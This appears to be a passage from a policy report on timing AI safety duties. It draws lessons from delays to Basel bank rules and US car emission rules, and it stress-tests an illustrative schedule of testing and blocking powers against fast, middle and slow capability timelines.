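The data on the ratios are good, but why banks raised them early is harder to establish. Investors and analysts compared banks by their "fully loaded" ratios, calculated as if the final rules already applied, so a bank that used the whole transition looked weak. Supervisors also pushed banks to raise their ratios early. American stress tests limited dividends at banks that did not plan for enough capital, and the European Banking Authority made large European banks reach a temporary 9% target by mid-2012. Benjamin Cohen and Michela Scatigna, economists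 at the Bank for International Settlements, found that most of the early improvement came from retained profits, and less from changes in how risky banks' assets appeared. Much of the early compliance therefore reflected real increases in capital, though it was only partly voluntary.

The later rules, by contrast, were delayed. In 2016 the Basel Committee agreed rules on market risk (the risk of losses on traded assets), to start in 2019. In December 2017 it completed the rest of the package and set January 2022 as the start date for both, then allowed another year because of the pandemic. National authorities added their own delays.

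| Place | First planned local start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025 | Most rules in force since then; market-risk rules due in January 2027 after two one-year delays |
| United Kingdom | January 2025 | Due in January 2027 after three delays; banks' own market-risk models due in 2028 |
| United States | July 2025 | First proposal abandoned; milder one published in March 2026; not in force |

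American banks fought the 2023 proposal with a large public campaign, including television advertisements, and regulators retreated. The EU and Britain then cited uncertainty about the American rules as a reason to delay theirs, since they did not want their banks to face higher costs than American rivals.

Visibility to outsiders explains part of the difference between the two packages. Anyone could compare two banks' capital ratios, so banks benefited from complying early. The market-risk rules required new data systems and complicated models, and a bank that finished early had no simple number to show investors. Memories of the crisis had also faded by the 2020s. Two packages are too few to separate these explanations reliably.

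AI duties currently look more like the second package, because customers can't easily tell whether one developer's risk assessment is better than another's. A law could change that by requiring independent evaluators to publish results in a common form, so that a developer that complied early could show customers how it compares.

### A test for delay requests

To tell a justified request for delay from a convenient one, regulators can ask what exactly is missing, whose fault that is, what would protect people in the meantime, and what the public would get in return.

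| Case | What was missing | Whose fault | Interim protection | Given in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Standards, guidelines, national authorities | Mostly public and standards bodies | Existing law only | Two new bans, but nothing extra from firms that got more time |
| Colorado, 2025 | Political agreement | Legislators and lobbyists | Existing law only | Nothing |
| American cars, 1973 | Proven technology for large cars | Disputed | Interim standards, stricter in California | Catalysts on most new cars |
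| EU market-risk rules, 2024 and 2025 | Certainty about American rules | Foreign regulators | Older capital rules | Nothing |

The scope and length of a delay should depend on what is missing. If a test for biological risks isn't ready, lawmakers can postpone the duty to run that test without postponing incident reporting or whistleblower protection. If the test will be four months late and developers need the preparation time the law originally gave them, the duty should start four months late. Under this approach, the EU could have kept the original date for employers' duty to inform workers.

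Fault matters because it affects how companies will behave next time. A firm that followed the rules should not suffer because a regulator was late, but no firm should gain from failing to prepare. Fault is sometimes shared, as with standards committees that include company experts. A company requesting a delay should then have to show its work, such as the drafts it submitted, the staff it assigned and the tests it tried. The 1970 law sensibly required proof of good faith, but the court case shows that a regulator also needs its own engineers to challenge what companies submit.

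An argument for delay based on foreign competition deserves particular caution, because neither the company nor the regulator can remove that competition. If the EU waits for America and America waits for China, the duty never starts. The concern is still legitimate when a rule would only move dangerous work to another country, but a legislature can then cover foreign developers that sell in its market, as the AI Act does, before it considers a delay.

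A frontier developer might ask for six more months before a mandatory cyber-attack test because too few licensed evaluators are available. If the shortage is real, the regulator is at fault, and a delay may be fair. But in return, the developer could restrict the model to vetted customers during the delay, report on its internal use each month, give access to the evaluators already embedded at the company, and lend computing power and staff to train new evaluators. If the developer agreed to those terms, the regulator might grant three months, for that test only. If the developer refused all of them, the shortage would probably not be its main concern.

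### Remedies and their record

A legislature can write alternatives to a general delay into the law before firms ask for one. The simplest is to extend the deadline for an individual firm. If five frontier developers face a duty and one cannot comply, a six-month extension for that firm leaves 6 company-months without the duty, while a six-month general delay leaves 30. In 1977 Congress gave American Motors, which bought its pollution technology from others, two extra years on nitrogen oxides, while larger carmakers had to meet the 1981 limit, so the weakest company no longer set the date for everyone. The evidence for individual extensions is fairly good, but it comes mostly from ordinary pollution. An extension would be a mistake if the developer that needed it also had the most dangerous model.

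Interim duties have the strongest record, based on the 1975 car standards. They are also the easiest to adapt to AI, because developers can already write reports, restrict access and admit evaluators. Legislators should specify in the law beforehand which duties apply during a delay. Otherwise they must negotiate those duties when companies have the most influence.

Fees for late compliance have a mixed record. In 2012 the truck maker Navistar could not meet a US limit on nitrogen oxides that its rivals already met. EPA let it keep selling for a fee of up to $1,919 an engine. The rivals sued, and a court struck down the arrangement that June because EPA had skipped public consultation. EPA issued a new rule with a higher fee, and Navistar switched to its rivals' technology. The fee avoided a shutdown and reduced Navistar's unfair advantage, but we can't tell from one company's case how much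 it sped up compliance.

The fee needs to exceed what a developer gains by delaying. Suppose a developer gains $5 million for each month it sells an untested model. A flat fee of $3 million a month would leave delay profitable indefinitely. If the fee starts at $3 million and rises by $1 million a month, delay is profitable for two months, breaks even in the third and loses money from the fourth. A fee can also make a breach feel like a purchase. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for late pick-ups, the number of late parents roughly doubled. Legislators can postpone a fee as easily as a duty. In 2025, when several carmakers faced large fines for missing the EU's carbon dioxide target, the EU let them average their results over three years.

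Charging a fee for lateness is therefore appropriate for paperwork or an audit, but not for a test for catastrophic risk, because no payment compensates for the harm if the untested model turns out to be dangerous.

Being able to save permits for later encouraged companies to cut sulphur emissions early, and investors rewarded banks that reached their capital ratios early, but regulators have nothing as valuable to offer under an AI law. They could give developers that comply early priority when evaluators are scarce, or publish a list of developers that have passed each test. Both would cost little, but there is no direct evidence that either would change a frontier developer's plans. Priority might matter more, since a few months can make a difference in the competition between these companies.

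Legislators can also limit officials' power to postpone rules. The EU's banking law let the Commission delay the market-risk rules by at most two years, and the Commission has now used both years. A third delay would need a new law, with public votes. Pressure then shifted from the timing of the rules to their content. In November 2025 the Commission consulted on temporary relief that would limit how much extra capital banks needed once the rules applied. A cap on delay should therefore also cover temporary reductions in what a duty requires.

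## A complete schedule tested against three timelines

A drafter can look for weak points in a schedule before it is enacted by working out what would happen if a dangerous capability arrived early, late or in between. Planners call this policy stress-testing or wind-tunnelling, the terms used in *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026). The drafter only has to determine which timelines the schedule would work under, without deciding which is most likely.

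British pandemic planning shows the risk of preparing for one future. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations for it did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. They propose testing governments against many AI crises without assigning a probability to any of them. This avoids arguments about forecasts, but whoever chooses the scenarios still influences the result. For example, 12 of 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism.

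The schedule below is an illustration, not a recommendation. Month 0 is the month the law enters into force.

| Duty | Latest start | Possible earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Month 3 | None |
| Risk assessments and outside evaluators | Month 9 | None |
| Mandatory testing | Month 24 | Three months after officials detect the trigger |
| Power to block training or release | Month 36 | One month after officials detect the trigger |

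Detection takes two months. Each duty starts on its fixed date or once detection and the extra months in the last column have passed, whichever comes first.

### Results on the three timelines

The dangerous capability arrives at month 9 on the fast timeline, month 24 on the middle one and month 60 on the slow one. The table shows how many months late each duty is. The first two duties are on time on all three timelines.

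| Design | Testing: fast | Testing: middle | Testing: slow | Blocking: fast | Blocking: middle | Blocking: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates only | 15 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| Trigger set at the dangerous level | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Trigger met six months earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, on the fast timeline, a developer meets the trigger in month 3 and officials detect it in month 5. The blocking power starts in month 6 and testing in month 8, one month before the capability arrives.

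A gap of a few months does much less damage than a gap of more than a year, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon catch up with closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models now perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a company released the dangerous model at once in month 9, an open-weight equivalent could appear between months 13 and 16. With fixed dates only, testing would start 8 to 11 months after that, when nobody could recall the copies. With a trigger at the dangerous level, testing would start in month 14, perhaps just in time. The lag for a particular dangerous skill may differ from the lag in general performance, but *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models also caught up within months in finding and confirming software flaws.

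The middle timeline makes the fixed dates look better than they are, because the capability arrives in the same month that testing starts. Had it arrived in month 20, testing would have been four months late. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes Robust Decision Making, a method that avoids relying on one lucky timeline by testing a plan across hundreds of possible futures. A drafter can do a simple version in a spreadsheet by trying every arrival month from 1 to 60. With fixed dates only, testing is late in 23 of the 60 cases and blocking in 35. A trigger at the dangerous level doesn't change the number of late cases, but it limits the delay to five months for testing and three for blocking. With six months' warning, testing is late in four cases and blocking in two, all when the capability arrives in the first four months.

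### Breaking the schedule

The next table starts from the best design, with six months' warning, and changes one or two things at a time. It leaves out the slow timeline because no duty is late on it in any of these cases.

| Change | Testing: fast | Testing: middle | Blocking: fast | Blocking: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection takes 12 months | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed dates move back 16 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
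| Both of the above | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Trigger never fires | 15 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Trigger never fires and dates move back 16 months | 31 | 16 | 43 | 28 |
| Existing models exempt from testing for 24 months | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing models exempt from testing for 3 months | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### Slow detection

Two months is an optimistic detection time. Under the EU's code of practice, outside evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, since they have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A proper evaluation would therefore take about one of the two months,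 and officials would have the other to arrange access, settle disputes about the results and make a decision.

The clock also assumes that officials see a model as soon as it meets the trigger. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected a public release. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If officials first see a model six months after it meets the trigger and then need two months to test it, the delay uses up the entire warning period. Testing is again five months late on the fast timeline, and blocking is three months late on the fast and middle ones.

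Relying on published research could take longer still. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in thousands of academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points, so the median paper was about a year behind. Most of the testing dates had to be estimated, however, and in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months. Publication adds further delay in both cases.

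If detection takes 12 months, the fixed date is what gets testing started in time on the middle timeline. The trigger still cuts the delay in blocking on the fast timeline from 27 months to 7. But a trigger set at the dangerous level would not make testing start any earlier, because officials would detect that level in month 21 and testing would start in month 24, the fixed date.

The illustrative schedule may also detect the trigger too late. On the fast timeline, officials must detect it by month 5, but the outside evaluators don't start until month 9. If detection has to wait for them, officials confirm the trigger in month 11, making testing five months late and blocking three months late. The evaluators would have to start by month 4 to prevent both delays. Alternatively, the law could require developers to measure the trigger themselves and report the result from month 3, together with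 incidents. Developers have an incentive to test weakly, so evaluators would need to check those results later.

### Duties that start only on paper

A trigger can put a duty into legal effect before anyone can carry it out. If work on the mandatory test starts in month 0 and takes 12 months, testing on the fast timeline is three months late even though the trigger worked. If the designers also need six months of findings from evaluators who start in month 9, the test is ready in month 15, six months late.

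Blocking has the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues asked whether a generally competent government could use various powers at short notice in AI crises. They judged that 12 of the 13 powers they rated usually needed advance preparation, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. The exact numbers mean little because this was a pilot covering 13 of 65 powers, each rated by at most two people. But the one-month start for blocking is plausible only if the regulator has already written the order, chosen the officials who can sign it and rehearsed the procedure with the companies. If blocking needed six months instead, it would be two months late on both the fast and middle timelines.

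Dutch flood planners face a similar problem because dikes take decades to plan and build. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) finds the last moment for a decision by counting back the time needed to build new defences from the point at which existing ones would fail. Under its approach, weak signals can justify preparation and research, but large investments usually need stronger ones. An AI regulator could likewise start drafting a test after a sharp fall in pretraining loss, without waiting for proof of a dangerous capability.

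Even that may be too late for the slowest work. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky when a measure takes long to prepare and a delay would have serious consequences. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations for AI may not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines. Test design and recruitment should therefore start in month 0, whatever the trigger shows. If the test is still not ready when the duty begins, a default rule can require an outside examination instead.

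### A shrinking warning

The calculation assumes a constant six months of warning, but faster progress shortens it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that have paused AI development, each of which must be able to respond if the other secretly resumes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. In Gan's example, the time the lagging country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 in two years, and the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months because deterring a breakout has become too expensive.

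That is a different problem with illustrative numbers, but a domestic trigger can fail in the same way. If six months of warning shrank in the same proportion, only 2.9 months would remain by month 24. Testing needs five months from trigger to start, and blocking needs three. On the middle timeline, the fixed date would still start testing in time, but blocking would start a few days late. If the capability arrived later, but before month 36, the gap before blocking started could be longer.

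One remedy is to lower the trigger when progress speeds up. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes this using an index of recent growth in frontier capability, partly because developers can time releases around a fixed threshold more easily than a moving one. As with movable dates, firms would find it harder to plan, and officials could disagree about the index.

A regulator can also test a trigger on the past. Haasnoot and colleagues checked a drought indicator against many artificial weather series under a strong-warming scenario, and in half of them the trend became statistically clear between about 2025 and 2035. An AI regulator could apply a proposed trigger to models released since 2023 and count how many months it would have fired before each known dangerous ability appeared. If that lead time is usually less than five months, the trigger is too high for this schedule.

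### Postponed dates

Suppose the legislature moves testing to month 40 and blocking to month 52, a 16-month delay like the EU's for high-risk uses. The delay has no effect on the fast and middle timelines, because there the trigger starts both duties before the original dates. This is a strong reason to put the trigger and the dates in separate clauses, so that a vote to postpone the dates does not automatically postpone the trigger.

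The protection lasts only while the trigger works. If the trigger never fires, the postponement makes testing 31 months late on the fast timeline and 16 months late on the middle one. If detection takes 12 months, a postponement that looked harmless makes testing nine months late on the middle timeline. A legislature considering a delay should therefore first ask for evidence that the trigger has been working.

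### A false alarm

Suppose officials wrongly announce in month 6 that a model has met the trigger. Testing then starts 15 months before its fixed date, in month 9, and the blocking power starts 29 months early, in month 7. No duty is late, but the schedule as drafted doesn't limit the burden of starting early.

A clause letting officials withdraw the alarm would help. If they discovered the mistake by month 12 and testing stopped, developers would have done 3 months of unnecessary testing before the fixed date instead of 15. The drafter also has to specify whether the trigger can fire again after a false alarm. If it can, blocking is on time on the middle timeline; otherwise it is 12 months late.

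For blocking, a time limit on each order, as suggested earlier for the emergency power, would contain the cost of a mistake.

### Exempt models

Suppose models released before testing starts are exempt for 24 months, and updated versions count as the same model. On the fast timeline, a developer releases a model in month 7, just before testing begins, and an update gives it the dangerous capability in month 9. The exemption lasts until month 32, so the model can go untested for 23 months after it gains the capability. A model can also gain ability without an update if it uses more computing power while answering, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

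A three-month exemption reduces the gap to two months. The duties on the company work best here, because incident reporting and outside evaluators cover the exempt model from the start. The blocking power also takes effect in time if the law applies it to all models. The regulator could then block a model based on an evaluator's warning, without a formal test, though the developer would probably contest the order.

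### Unneeded months on the slow timeline

On the slow timeline, the schedule requires 57 months of incident reporting, 51 months of risk assessments and outside evaluation, and 36 months of testing before the capability arrives. The blocking power is also in force for 24 months without a danger to justify it. During these months the measures protect no one from that capability, because it doesn't exist yet, though reports and evaluators may reveal other harms and help officials write a better test.

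The 36 months of testing are the largest burden. If five developers each released three models a year, there would be 45 tests. At 20 business days per test, these would take a single evaluation team 900 business days, or about four years. Testing could also delay each release by up to four weeks.

Without the fixed date, the trigger would start testing in month 59 and avoid 35 of the 36 months of unneeded testing, but if the trigger failed, there would be no testing at all. Moving the fixed date from month 24 to month 36 is a compromise. It avoids 12 months of testing on the slow timeline, but adds 12 uncovered months on each of the other two if the trigger misses. If each timeline has a one-in-three chance and the trigger has a 30% chance of missing, the later date avoids an average of 4 months of unneeded testing and adds an average of 2.4 uncovered months. It is worthwhile only if an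 uncovered month is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a month of unneeded testing. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, month 24 is the better choice.

The blocking power is easier to justify as insurance. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the powers needed only in the very worst scenarios were all ways of containing AI, such as cutting off computing power or stopping a model's use. A government rarely needs such powers, and keeping them in reserve imposes little burden. They should still have limits, since officials may be tempted to use them for other purposes.

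### A checklist for a draft schedule

1. Calculate the gap if the capability arrives before the first fixed date. With dates alone, testing was 15 months late on the fast timeline and blocking was 27.
2. Compare the warning with the response time. Testing needed at least five months' warning and blocking three. A trigger at the dangerous level gave none.
3. Find out who measures the trigger before the evaluators start. Waiting for them made testing five months late on the fast timeline.
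4. Check that detection covers internal models. Six months of secrecy cancelled six months of warning.
5. Ask whether officials can carry out the duty on the earliest day it could start. A test that depended on evaluators' findings was six months late even with a perfect trigger.
6. Look for a fixed date behind every trigger. When detection took 12 months, that date kept testing on time on the middle timeline.
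7. See whether a vote to postpone the dates would also disable the trigger. With both gone, blocking was 43 months late on the fast timeline.
8. Make sure that officials can withdraw a false alarm and that the trigger can fire again. A trigger that worked only once left blocking 12 months late on the middle timeline.
9. Measure every exemption against the speed at which capabilities spread. An exemption of 24 months left a 23-month gap, while one of three months left two.
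10. Count the unneeded months if the capability comes late, and reduce the most expensive ones first. Here that meant 36 months of testing.
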